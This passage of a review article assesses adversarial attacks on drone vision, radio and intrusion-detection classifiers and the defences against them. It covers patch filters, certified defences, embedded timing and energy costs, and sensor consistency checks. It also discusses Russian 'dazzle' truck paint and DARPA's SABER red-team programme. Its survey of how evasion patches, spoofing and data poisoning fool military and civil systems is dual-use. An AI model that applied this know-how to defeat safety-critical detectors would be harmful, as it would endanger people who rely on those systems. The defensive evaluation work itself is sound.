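|---|---|---|
| Clean signals | About 63.5% | 70.0% |
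| PGD, weakest setting | At most 35.1% | 42.3% |
| PGD, strongest setting | At most 30.8% | 37.1% |
| DeepFool, strongest setting | 30.2% | 60.1% |
| C&W, strongest setting | 32.1% | 61.3% |

Liu and colleagues conclude that adversarial training generalises poorly to attacks not used in training, but their results don't clearly support this. The adversarially trained classifier was about as accurate under DeepFool and C&W, which were new to it, as under strong PGD attacks, which it had been trained on. The gap between it and the denoising network widened because the denoising network did much better against the unfamiliar attacks. The strength settings of different attacks are also hard to compare.

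Both defences reduced clean accuracy considerably. With lighter cleaning, the same classifier recognised 80.4% of clean signals, so it would probably do at least as well with no cleaning. On that basis, the denoising network lost at least ten percentage points and adversarial training lost about 17 or more. The denoising network also has to process every incoming signal, and Liu and colleagues do not report how long this takes. It takes few resources to train, but it could add a delay that is too long for a small receiver.

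*Explainable Deep Learning Based Adversarial Defense for Automatic Modulation Classification* (2025) gives better evidence on attacks that differ from those used in training. In simulations with 11 modulation types, adversarial training did relatively well when the training and test attacks were of the same type. A classifier trained on weak PGD attacks was competitive against equally weak ones, but fell behind the paper's own defence as attack strength increased to as much as four times the training level. Against C&W attacks, adding random noise worked better than adversarial training. Classifiers therefore need to be tested against other types of attack, and stronger ones, than those they were trained on.

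The paper's own defence first checks whether somebody has manipulated a signal, then removes the most damaging samples and retrains the classifier on the rest. It raised accuracy by about 34 percentage points under the strongest PGD attack. The receiver needs known signals that have undergone the same attack, and in the paper the transmitter sends these in advance. Cooperating radios could do this, but the pilot of an intruding drone has no reason to. The detection step also wrongly flagged about 3% of clean signals, or about 18 a minute for a station that examines ten clean signals a second.

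### Adversarial training for network traffic and sound

Published results for intrusion detectors look much better. *Enhancing IoT Intrusion Detection Systems through Adversarial Training* (2025) reports 95.3% accuracy on clean traffic from networked devices, none of them drones, and 94.5% under the one-step fast gradient sign method. Resistance to a one-step attack is weak evidence that the detector would resist a more persistent attacker.

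Kabir, Mowla and colleagues report in *GIIDS-AR* that adversarial training raised a drone telemetry detector's accuracy to 99.0% and its F1 score to 99.8%, after attacks had sharply reduced performance. These figures cannot come from the same two-class test, because the F1 score can be at most 99.5% when accuracy is 99.0%. They may describe different attacks. The detector was tested on datasets not used in training, drawn from live and simulated flights, which is a stronger design than a random split.

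These results concern stored data, and near-perfect recovery is unusual elsewhere in the field. In *Behavior-Aware and Generalizable Defense Against Black-Box Adversarial Attacks for ML-Based IDS*, Ennaji, Benkhelifa and Mancini (2025) judge that existing defences for intrusion detectors, including adversarial training, often fall short in practice.

The closest evidence for sound-based drone detection comes from bird sound classification. *Adversarial Training Improves Generalization Under Distribution Shifts in Bird Sound Classification* (2025) reports that moderate adversarial training improved performance on clean recordings for both networks tested. The method therefore need not reduce clean accuracy, especially when recordings come from new places. Drone detectors are also less accurate on unfamiliar recordings, so the method would be worth trying on them, but results from birdsong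 are only weak evidence of how it would work on rotor noise.

### Filters and patch masking

Filters such as blurring and compression remove fine detail from the detector's input without changing the detector itself. In the side-street tests, JPEG compression worked well against patches of random pixels, but with an optimised patch it raised the score only from 0.36 to 0.42. Randomised smoothing did slightly worse than no filter, and even a patch of random pixels lowered its score to 0.46. This fits the theory, which does not guarantee that smoothing protects against strong patches.

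Masking defences try to find the patch and cover it. PAD, the best of the filters in that comparison, looks for areas with unusual statistics. In one example image, PAD found only one of two patches, and the detector still missed the car whose patch was covered. Wang and colleagues suggest that patches stand out less in cluttered areas such as construction sites.

*PatchBlock* (Chattopadhyay, Basit and colleagues, 2026) presents a masking filter designed for small computers. The filter cuts the image into overlapping windows and measures how strongly each one depends statistically on its neighbours. A set of decision trees then picks out the windows that are easiest to separate from the rest. The filter replaces each of these suspicious windows with a simplified version that keeps 85% to 90% of its information, which weakens the patch without blacking out part of the image.

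On ImageNet photographs, a well-known adversarial patch reduced the accuracy of the classifier ResNet-50 from 79.5% to 3.0%, and the defence PatchBlock restored it to 68.7%. On one person-detection dataset, PatchBlock raised performance from 14.28% to 92.86%. These percentages match 2 and 13 out of 14, so that test may have been very small.

The filter treats a fixed share of windows as suspicious in every image, so it also alters images that contain no patch. Chattopadhyay and colleagues say it reduces accuracy on clean images only minimally, but they give no figures for clean images after filtering. The missing figures matter more for aerial images, because the most unusual window in a picture of a field may contain the only vehicle.

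### Certified patch defences

A certified patch defence guarantees that no patch up to a stated size can change the answer. De-randomised smoothing does this by classifying narrow strips of the image separately and counting each result as a vote. If there are 100 strips and a patch can touch at most 20 of them, it could at worst move 20 votes from the leading class to the runner-up, which narrows the lead by 40. The patch therefore cannot overturn a vote of 75 to 25, whatever it looks like.

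The guarantee lowers accuracy, because a narrow strip often shows too little of an image to recognise anything. In the comparison by Chattopadhyay and colleagues, de-randomised smoothing classified 35.0% of patched images correctly, and PatchGuard, another certified defence, 31.0%. PatchBlock's 68.7% is about twice as high, but that result applies to one particular patch and has no guarantee.

Voting is also slow. Classifying 100 strips would take about seven seconds on the smallest board Chattopadhyay and colleagues used, if ResNet-50 took as long on each strip as on a whole image. Wang and colleagues note that certified defences for object detectors are rare.

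### Frame rates and energy use

PatchBlock is one of the few patch defences with timings on embedded boards. Chattopadhyay and colleagues ran its filter on the main processor and the neural network on the graphics processor. The table shows their times per image converted to frames per second.

| Computer | ResNet-50 alone | Filter, 224 by 224 pixels | Filter, 416 by 416 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|
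| Laptop | 56 | 14 | 3.1 |
| Jetson Orin | 16 | 4.9 | 1.3 |
| Jetson Orin Nano | 14 | 3.1 | 0.7 |

The paper argues that the filter preserves the system's speed because the two processors work at the same time. But the slower stage limits the system's speed, and the filter is the slower stage on all three computers. Passing two to four images at a time to the filter keeps the graphics processor busier, but the paper gives no combined frame rate for this arrangement.

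Processing images in batches also cannot shorten the wait for a single frame. On the Orin Nano, filtering one image for person detection took 1.38 seconds. A drone flying at 5 metres per second, as one did in the FlyTrap trials, covers almost 7 metres in that time. The filter is therefore too slow for steering, but it would suit inspection pictures that nobody needs immediately, or an occasional check on a suspicious frame.

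Chattopadhyay and colleagues estimate that the filter uses 15.83 joules per batch, compared with 20.57 and 48.87 for two other patch filters. If a batch holds two to four images, that is roughly 4 to 8 joules per image, and filtering three images a second would draw 12 to 24 watts. Over half an hour, this would use 6 to 12 watt-hours, or 30 to 60% of the battery in a small drone that carries 20 watt-hours. They measured power on the laptop, and a low-power board would probably use less. Even so, a defence that needs no training can shorten every flight because it drains the battery.

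### Small ensembles

An ensemble combines several models in the hope that an input that fools one will not fool the others. Running three networks of the same size takes about three times the computation of running one. Sharifi and colleagues consider ensembles of vision models too demanding for the processors on small drones. Ensembles are more practical for intrusion detectors, which handle much smaller inputs.

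Richeson and colleagues passed Tello flight data and network traffic through a Transformer (a neural network that compares every part of a sequence with every other part) and then an LSTM. They trained this combination only on normal flights so that it would flag anything unusual. It was 94.5% accurate on ordinary attacks and 90.3% to 93.3% accurate under three evasion attacks. The best single model, a Transformer trained on both normal and hostile data, was 98.9% accurate on ordinary attacks but only 76.3% to 87.0% accurate under the evasion attacks.

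The ensemble therefore scores 4.4 points lower when nobody is trying to evade it, but about 12 points higher on average when somebody is. Combining the models may not have caused the gain, because the single models were also trained differently. Training the ensemble on labelled attacks, or a single model on normal flights alone, would separate the two explanations.

Combining models is not a sufficient defence by itself. The random forest that Aboelmagd and colleagues tested was an ensemble too, and it missed most of the altered rows. Trees trained on the same data tend to make the same mistakes.

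### Smaller and compressed models

A drone maker can shrink a model by quantising it (storing each parameter with fewer bits) or pruning it (removing parameters that contribute little). YOLOv3 has over 60 million parameters and takes up 241 megabytes at four bytes each. At one byte each, it would take up about 60 megabytes.

Neither step is a defence in itself. In the linear detector from the theory, an aligned change exploits the signs of the weights. Rounding a weight from 0.0103 to 0.01 does not change its sign, so a change computed for the full model would still move the compressed model's score almost as far. Compression can also undo a defence, since robust models tend to need more capacity than ordinary ones. Manufacturers should therefore measure robustness on the compressed model that the drone will run.

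Choosing a smaller network is another way to save memory. Wang and colleagues applied ARMOR to YOLOv11n, which has 3 million parameters and takes up 5 MB. When they tested it with a patch computed for YOLOv3, the network's average score stayed at 0.68, whereas with ordinary fine-tuning it dropped from 0.66 to 0.55. This is encouraging for small aircraft, but they did not test the network with a patch computed for YOLOv11n itself, and they neither quantised nor pruned it.

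### Checks across time and between sensors

A drone can compare a model's output with its output from earlier frames using almost no extra computation. For example, taking the median of the last five bounding-box sizes removes an error that lasts one or two frames and delays the result by about two frames. It does not protect against a printed pattern that stays in view for the whole approach.

Inertial sensors provide a more independent comparison. Suppose a follow-me drone is 12 metres from a person, whose box is 100 pixels high. In the next second, the accelerometers show that the drone has moved 1 metre closer. If the person is standing still, the box should grow to about 109 pixels. Suppose it shrinks to 50 instead. Half the height implies twice the distance, or 24 metres, and the person would have to be running away at

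$$u=\frac{d_0\,h_0/h_1-d_0+m}{t}=\frac{24-12+1}{1}=13\ \text{metres per second}$$

where $d_0$ and $h_0$ are the old distance and box height, $h_1$ is the new height, $m$ the drone's own movement towards the person and $t$ the time. No sprinter is that fast, so something is wrong with the box. An accelerometer error of 0.05 metres per second squared would change $m$ by only 2.5 centimetres in one second, so drift hardly matters over such a short time. The drone does need a rough starting distance, which it can estimate by assuming a typical height for a person.

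A person stepping behind a low wall could trigger the same alarm, but that false alarm does little harm because flying forward would be wrong in either case. The check takes a few calculations per frame and uses sensors every drone carries, but someone has to choose the speed limit and test it on ordinary flights.

The calculation illustrates the principle and is not a flight result. Measured results for consistency checks are mixed. Three published checks failed to stop FlyTrap reliably, but a camera-inertial method that Zeng and colleagues reviewed detected nearly all the satellite spoofing attacks in its tests.

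### Shared failures and false alarms

A second sensor compensates for the first only when the two fail for different reasons. Suppose a camera and a lidar each miss 10% of obstacles. If their failures are independent, both miss 1% of obstacles. If half of each sensor's misses happen in thick fog that blinds both, they both miss at least 5%. Sharifi and colleagues report that a physical object can mislead several types of sensor at once, and that redundancy checks fail when all the false inputs agree. They also point out that many cheap drones rely on an ordinary colour camera, with no second sensor to check its images against.

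Harmless conditions can look like an attack. According to Sharifi and colleagues, shadows, fog, rain and lens flare often resemble the artefacts that image filters are designed to detect. Adding more checks raises the chance of a false alarm. If five independent checks each have a 1% chance of a false alarm during a flight, the chance of at least one is 4.9%. Requiring two alarms before the drone reacts lowers the chance of a false reaction to about 0.1%, but the drone then won't react to any attack that only one check can detect.

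### What the drone should do after an alarm

A check's alarm is useful only if the drone can respond to it safely. Most commercial drones hover or return home after losing their satellite position, but Sharifi and colleagues warn that both responses can be unsafe. Returning home normally requires the position the drone has just lost, and hovering may keep the drone within reach of whoever is interfering with it.

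The response should therefore depend on which input is in doubt. If it is the tracker, the drone can stop approaching the person and hold its position with its other sensors. If it is the satellite receiver, the drone may do better to slow down and land while its inertial estimate is still good. For a ground station, the natural response is to ask a person to look. Khanfor and colleagues recommend human oversight of critical decisions because the computing it requires is acceptable, though it still takes up the operator's attention.

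Attackers can also exploit an automatic response. If every alarm grounds the drone, anyone who can set off the alarm can end the mission. Stopping an approach is a minor interruption, so a fairly weak alarm can trigger it. Landing in an unknown place has its own risks, so it needs stronger evidence, ideally from more than one sensor.

### Why fixed attacks overstate a defence

A test with one attack gives only an upper limit on robustness, because another attack may succeed where that one failed. Suppose one attack fools a detector on 300 of 1,000 images and another fools it on 400, with 150 images in common. Measured separately, the detector's robust accuracy is 70% against the first attack and 60% against the second. But at least one of the attacks succeeds on 550 images, so robust accuracy against both is at most 45%.

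New defences are particularly prone to this error, because an attack designed for the unprotected model may work poorly against the protected one. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine defences from a leading machine-learning conference. Seven owed their apparent success to unhelpful gradients, which kept standard attacks from finding errors that were still there. Suitable attacks defeated six of the seven completely and the other in part.

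Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues found in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) that it had become common for researchers to attack their own defences with full knowledge of how they work, but that these adaptive attacks were often too weak. They circumvented 13 published defences whose designers had already attempted adaptive tests. Designers naturally put more effort into a defence than into breaking it, so a test by somebody else is stronger evidence.

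Recent evaluations still vary in whether they adapt the attack to the defence. Wang and colleagues computed new patches against ARMOR and varied the attack. For the filters in their comparison, they used a patch computed against the fine-tuned detector without the filter. A patch that took the filter into account might have lowered those scores further, so the comparison tested ARMOR more severely than the filters. Chattopadhyay and colleagues assume an attacker who knows about PatchBlock, but they tested it only with existing patch attacks, so their figures show how well it handles patches designed without taking it into account.

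The results of Liu and colleagues contain two signs of a weak test. With the heaviest cleaning, the system recognised 39.0% of signals under a PGD attack but only 37.7% of clean ones. An attacker who knew the whole system could do at least as well by leaving the signal alone. AutoAttack, a demanding standard set of four attacks, also did less damage than PGD at the same strength in the setting used for the main comparison. Both results would make sense if the attacks targeted the classifier without its denoising network, but Liu and colleagues do not specify whether the attacks included it. The system's accuracy of about 60% under unfamiliar attacks is best treated as optimistic until somebody attacks the complete system.

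### Tests on drone hardware

Sharifi and colleagues conclude that, among defences for cameras and lidar, "few techniques have been tested on actual sUAS hardware" (small drones). Researchers have validated most of these defences on standard image collections or in laboratories. The review gives no count, but recent work on low-cost defences fits its description. ARMOR was tested on drone footage and printed patches, with no timings on a small computer. The PatchBlock tests did include such timings but used no drone images. Liu and colleagues used a desktop graphics card and a general collection of radio signals.

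Satellite navigation is a partial exception, since some of the spoofing checks Zeng and colleagues reviewed were tested on data from drone flights. Those checks mostly use values the receiver already produces, so they are much easier to run on a drone than a neural network that needs a graphics processor.

Without hardware tests, the measurements leave out problems specific to aircraft, though the defences may still work. Vibration blurs the images, the defence competes with the autopilot for processing time, and both drain the flight battery. ARMOR's drop from 0.92 to 0.65 on blurred but unpatched cars shows how much an ordinary change in conditions can matter. Without staging an attack, a drone maker could learn a lot by running a defence on the aircraft's computer during routine flights and recording the frame rate, battery use and number of false alarms.

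## Battlefield reports and official test programmes

Battlefields might provide the evidence that laboratories lack, because both sides in a war have reason to mislead each other's drones. In late May 2026, photographs of Russian military trucks painted black and white began to appear on social media. Many commentators interpreted the paint as an attempt to defeat the machine-learning models in Ukrainian attack drones.

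### What the photographs show

Newdick (2026) described several of the pictures in *Russian Trucks Get ‘Dazzle’ Paint To Throw Off AI-Enabled Drones*, an article for the defence news site The War Zone. They show Ural and KAMAZ heavy trucks in at least two patterns, one of roughly straight stripes and one of leaf-like swirls. The paint covers most outer surfaces, down to the tyres.

The photographs therefore show that some trucks carried such paint, but not how many others did, who chose the patterns, or whether a drone ever filmed one of the trucks.

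The paint's purpose is inferred. www1.ru's *"Zebra" vs. Hornet UAV* (2026) links it to the Hornet, a US-made drone that Ukraine uses against supply routes, but cites only "available information". According to Modern Ghana's *Why Russian trucks in Ukraine are covered in ‘zebra’ camouflage* (2026), a reprint of a France 24 article, Russian military bloggers gave a similar explanation. James Patton Rogers, a drone warfare researcher at Cornell University, thought the aim was almost certainly to complicate drone targeting.

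The inference is reasonable, because stripes make a truck easier for a person to notice. But the British navy's original "dazzle" paint of 1917 was also conspicuous, and it was meant to make submarine crews misjudge a ship's course and speed. Stripes might conceivably confuse a drone's human pilot in the same way, though a pilot who can steer the drone until impact relies less on such estimates than a crew aiming a torpedo.

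### Unfamiliar paint and optimised patterns

Todd Humphreys, an aerospace engineer at the University of Texas at Austin, gave the most widely repeated explanation of how the paint could work. In Euromaidan Press' *Russia paints military trucks with zebra stripes to confuse Ukrainian drone AI* (2026), he says it pushes vehicles "out of distribution", meaning that they no longer resemble the images the classifier learned from. Geert De Cubber of Belgium's Royal Military Academy says models learn to associate shape, texture, markings and colours with each type of target. Russian vehicles often share camouflage and markings, so a model may come to rely on them.

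This mechanism does not require an optimised pattern, and the published reports give no indication that anyone optimised the paint against a model. The paint is still an evasion attack if it makes a model fail, but it is closer to the unoptimised controls in patch experiments than to the optimised patches.

Unoptimised changes can still cause errors when they are large. In the linear detector from the theory, random changes of 0.5 to all 10,000 pixels would typically move the score by 0.5, half as much as the faint aligned change. The ordinary decals that Shrestha and colleagues used as controls hid few vehicles from detectors but hid a third of the vehicles from one segmentation model. Paint over a whole truck changes far more of its appearance than a decal does, so neither result can be used to predict how well the stripes would work.

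If a model fails on stripes because its training data had none, adding striped examples should improve it. Retraining on one pattern optimised to fool the model gives less assurance, because an attacker can optimise a new pattern against the retrained model.

### How long the effect could last

Humphreys said that "any specific paint job would have a brief shelf life", according to his laboratory's page, Radionavigation Lab's *Dazzle Camouflage Confuses AI Drones* (2026). Developers would have to retrain the classifier on thousands of images of painted vehicles, and the painters could then change the scheme, starting the cycle again. A spokesperson for Brave1, Ukraine's state-backed defence technology platform, described a similar contest in which Russian forces test new camouflage and Ukrainian developers adapt.

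The length of each cycle depends on how quickly developers can collect images. Images accumulate slowly if only a few trucks carry a pattern, but then the paint protects only those trucks. Developers get the images much sooner if the whole supply fleet carries it. They can also generate training images digitally, as Newdick points out, although it is unclear how well this would work against an endless series of new patterns.

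Retraining could also cause false alarms. Branka Marijan, a researcher at the Canadian organisation Project Ploughshares, warns that a system trained too aggressively on a particular pattern may flag a logo on a civilian vehicle or something printed on a building. Newdick suggests that drones could learn to target the stripes, because nothing else on the battlefield looks like them. That argument is weaker far behind the front, where military trucks may share roads with civilian traffic. A false alarm there could endanger civilians.

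### Human operators and thermal cameras

The main objection to the paint's usefulness is that people still take part in the attacks. Brave1's spokesperson said that drone strikes are "always authorized by a human". Hornet operators can confirm or change targets that the onboard software identifies, according to Euromaidan Press. In July, Radionavigation Lab's *Machine Vision Arms Race Continues in Ukraine* (2026) noted that remote human operators still fly battlefield drones.

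How much a person helps depends on what the software shows them. An operator who watches the whole video will probably notice a striped truck sooner than a green one, but one who sees only the vehicles that the software has flagged can't correct a miss. Newdick therefore presumes that the paint is meant to defeat the automatic search, before a person has seen the truck. The Hornet also lets one operator supervise several drones, which leaves less time to watch each video.

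Marijan says the paint would also give very little protection against a drone that relied mainly on heat, since stripes do not change how a vehicle looks in infrared. Nick Reynolds of the Royal United Services Institute, a British defence think tank, says the result would depend on how the drone combines its cameras, and on whether the paint reduces the truck's thermal signature or comes with thermal camouflage. One of the Russian bloggers who reported the stripes doubted that they would affect modern algorithms at all.

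### Why battlefield reports do not settle the question

Nobody appears to have published a measurement of the paint's effect on drone recognition. Radionavigation Lab says experts "confirm" that such patterns can mislead optical systems, but the explanation it quotes describes how classifiers work and includes no test. Newdick's report leaves open whether the paint works.

The closest precedent is from 2023, when Russian forces laid car tyres on the wings of parked bombers. Schuyler Moore, then chief technology officer of US Central Command, said in 2024 that many computer vision models have difficulty recognising a plane with tyres on its wings. Moore's statement supports the idea that crude changes can mislead a model. But Moore gave no failure rate, and recognising an aircraft from directly above is a different task from recognising a truck on a road.

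Footage from the war is a poor substitute for a test because successful strikes are much more likely to become public. For example, Khomenko, in *Ukraine’s “Hornet” Drone Is Now Hunting Russian Trucks on Its Own*, describes a video that appeared on social media in April and shows a Hornet hitting a Russian truck. A drone that flew past a truck without recognising it would leave much less interesting footage. Let $h$ be the share of attacks that hit, $a$ the share of hits that someone publishes, and $b$ the share of misses that someone publishes. The share of published attacks that hit is then

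$$\frac{ha}{ha+(1-h)b}$$

Suppose people publish videos of half of the hits and 1% of the misses. If drones hit plain trucks in 60% of attacks and striped trucks in 30%, hits will make up 98.7% of the published attacks on plain trucks and 95.5% of those on striped ones. A viewer could hardly tell from the videos that the paint had halved the hit rate.

Even a complete record of losses would be hard to interpret, because commanders are likely to paint stripes on the trucks that face the most danger. Suppose plain trucks use quiet roads and are lost on 2% of trips, while striped trucks use dangerous roads and are lost on 6% of trips, down from 8% without stripes. The striped trucks would have three times the loss rate of the plain ones, even though the stripes had cut their losses by a quarter.

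Several countermeasures also change at once. Newdick mentions cages, nets and spikes on Russian vehicles, and both sides jam radio links. If a unit paints its trucks in the same month that it fits cages and adds jammers, a fall in losses cannot be attributed to the paint. A fair comparison would need similar trucks with and without paint, on the same roads at the same time, and a record of every drone that passed them, including those that did not attack. The record would also need to show whether a person or a model chose each target, which published videos rarely show.

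### What DARPA's SABER programme is meant to test

The US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) has started a programme of controlled field tests called Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness, or SABER. Its premise, according to DARPA's *SABER* page, is that nobody has practically demonstrated adversarial attacks in operational settings, so the security risks of battlefield systems that use AI "remain largely unknown".

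DARPA's call for proposals for the SABER programme, *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)* (2025), treats published success rates as an upper bound that real attacks may not reach. This is because researchers usually assume exact control of a model's input and full access to its parameters, and they leave out changing light, weather, distance and viewing angle.

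The conflicting results with printed patches support DARPA's doubts, but calling laboratory results an "upper bound" goes too far. Some laboratory attacks were weak, such as the patch computed for the small YOLOv5 detector, and an attacker in the field may combine methods that laboratories test separately.

SABER recruits a red team, specialists who play the attacker, and lets them combine physical objects, adversarial machine learning, computer intrusion and electronic warfare. Their attacks must take effect through an AI component, so they may break into a computer to alter a perception model but not to take direct control of the steering. The programme concentrates on models that classify or interpret sensor data and excludes generative models.

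According to DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025), the red team receives no passwords, model parameters or ready-made backdoors at the start. The exercises will compare white-box, grey-box and black-box access, plus a further level called "hidden-box". They will also include poisoned data, but the defending team will not necessarily train on it. Most poisoning experiments put the bad examples straight into the training set, so they do not test whether defenders would train on them.

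### From ground vehicles to drones

*Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)* (Bastian, 2025), a set of slides for prospective contractors, describes a plan for two exercises, each with four experiments over nine months. Nathaniel Bastian, a US Army officer, manages the SABER programme.

| | Ground vehicle exercise | Drone exercise |
|---|---|---|
| System | Vehicle that drives itself across terrain to a goal | Rotary-wing drone on a reconnaissance or strike mission |
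| Sensors | Optical, thermal, satellite navigation, lidar and radar | Optical, possibly thermal |
| Performance without attack | Average speed | Share of missions completed |
| Red team's aim | Lower the average speed | Make more missions fail |

Both exercises are closed-loop tests. A person supervises each system, and DARPA intends to judge the red team partly by its effect on that person's decisions. Unlike photographs of striped trucks, the drone exercise could therefore provide direct evidence on whether human supervision limits the damage.

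The programme's main score is red-team effectiveness:

$$R=\frac{1}{\theta_P P+\theta_T T+\theta_C C},\qquad P=\frac{N}{B}$$

$B$ is the system's performance without an attack and $N$ its performance under attack. $T$ and $C$ are the time and cost of producing the attack, scaled to a common range, and the weights $\theta$ add up to one. The target $R$ is 20% above the baseline in the third experiment and 40% above it in the fourth.

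Suppose a vehicle averages 10 metres per second normally and 6 under attack, so $P$ is 0.6. With equal weights and with $T$ and $C$ both at 0.5, $R$ is 1.88. If the red team then prepares the same attack faster and lowers $T$ to 0.2, $R$ rises 23% to 2.31. This meets the third experiment's target, even though the attack slows the vehicle no more than before. A published rise in $R$ would therefore be weak evidence of greater vulnerability unless the three components were also reported separately.

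The slides also list the mission failure rate as $N$ for the drone exercise. Under that definition, a more successful attack would raise $P$ and lower the red team's score. The formula works as intended only if $N$ is the share of missions the drone completes under attack.

### Contracts, schedule and results

DARPA's 2026 contracts include $3.9 million for BAE Systems and $4.7 million for Lockheed Martin (Military Aerospace, *Lockheed Martin, BAE to defend military artificial intelligence (AI) from data poisoning*, 2026). In May, Kitware (2026), a US software company, announced a two-year, $4 million contract to lead work on physical-world attacks and take part in field tests. The three contracts total about $12.6 million.

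DARPA told contractors that SABER is for assessing vulnerabilities, not for defence, so the word "defend" in the Military Aerospace headline is misleading. The red team will share its findings with the teams whose systems it attacks, but making those systems more robust is outside the programme. SABER may show which weaknesses matter in the field without showing whether a low-cost defence would fix them.

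The drone exercise is due to start 13 months into the programme. SIGNAL Media's *DOD Agency Propelling the Evolution of AI Red Teaming* describes four months of planning, nine months with ground vehicles, nine with drones and a final stage for writing up the lessons. DARPA originally expected the programme to begin in November 2025, so the drone exercise would have started in December 2026. But HigherGov (2026), a database of government contracts, lists BAE's contract as running from 1 February 2026 to 31 January 2028. If the programme's 24 months match those dates, the drone exercise will not begin until March 2027.

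DARPA does not appear to have published results from either exercise, so the public information about SABER covers only its plans. The results may stay secret, because participants in the exercises need security clearance and DARPA must approve any publication in advance. A continued lack of published results would therefore not be evidence of whether the attacks had worked.

### Testing requirements for manipulated inputs

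SABER is an experiment, and no drone has to pass it before entering service. According to Bastian's slides, the US Department of Defense has an established sequence of cybersecurity tests that ends with a simulated attack on the working system. In March 2025, no equivalent sequence existed for AI, and no part of the department had proper guidelines for certifying an AI red team.

As adopted in 2024, the European Union's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to resist attempts to exploit their weaknesses, including data poisoning and inputs designed to cause mistakes. It sets no test distance, attack strength or pass rate. The act exempts systems built solely for military use. The requirement does not apply directly to civil drones that fall under EU aircraft certification, but the European Commission must take it into account when it writes aviation rules. A manufacturer would need those more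 detailed rules to know, for example, whether a detector must withstand a printed pattern in flight or only edited pixels in a stored photograph.
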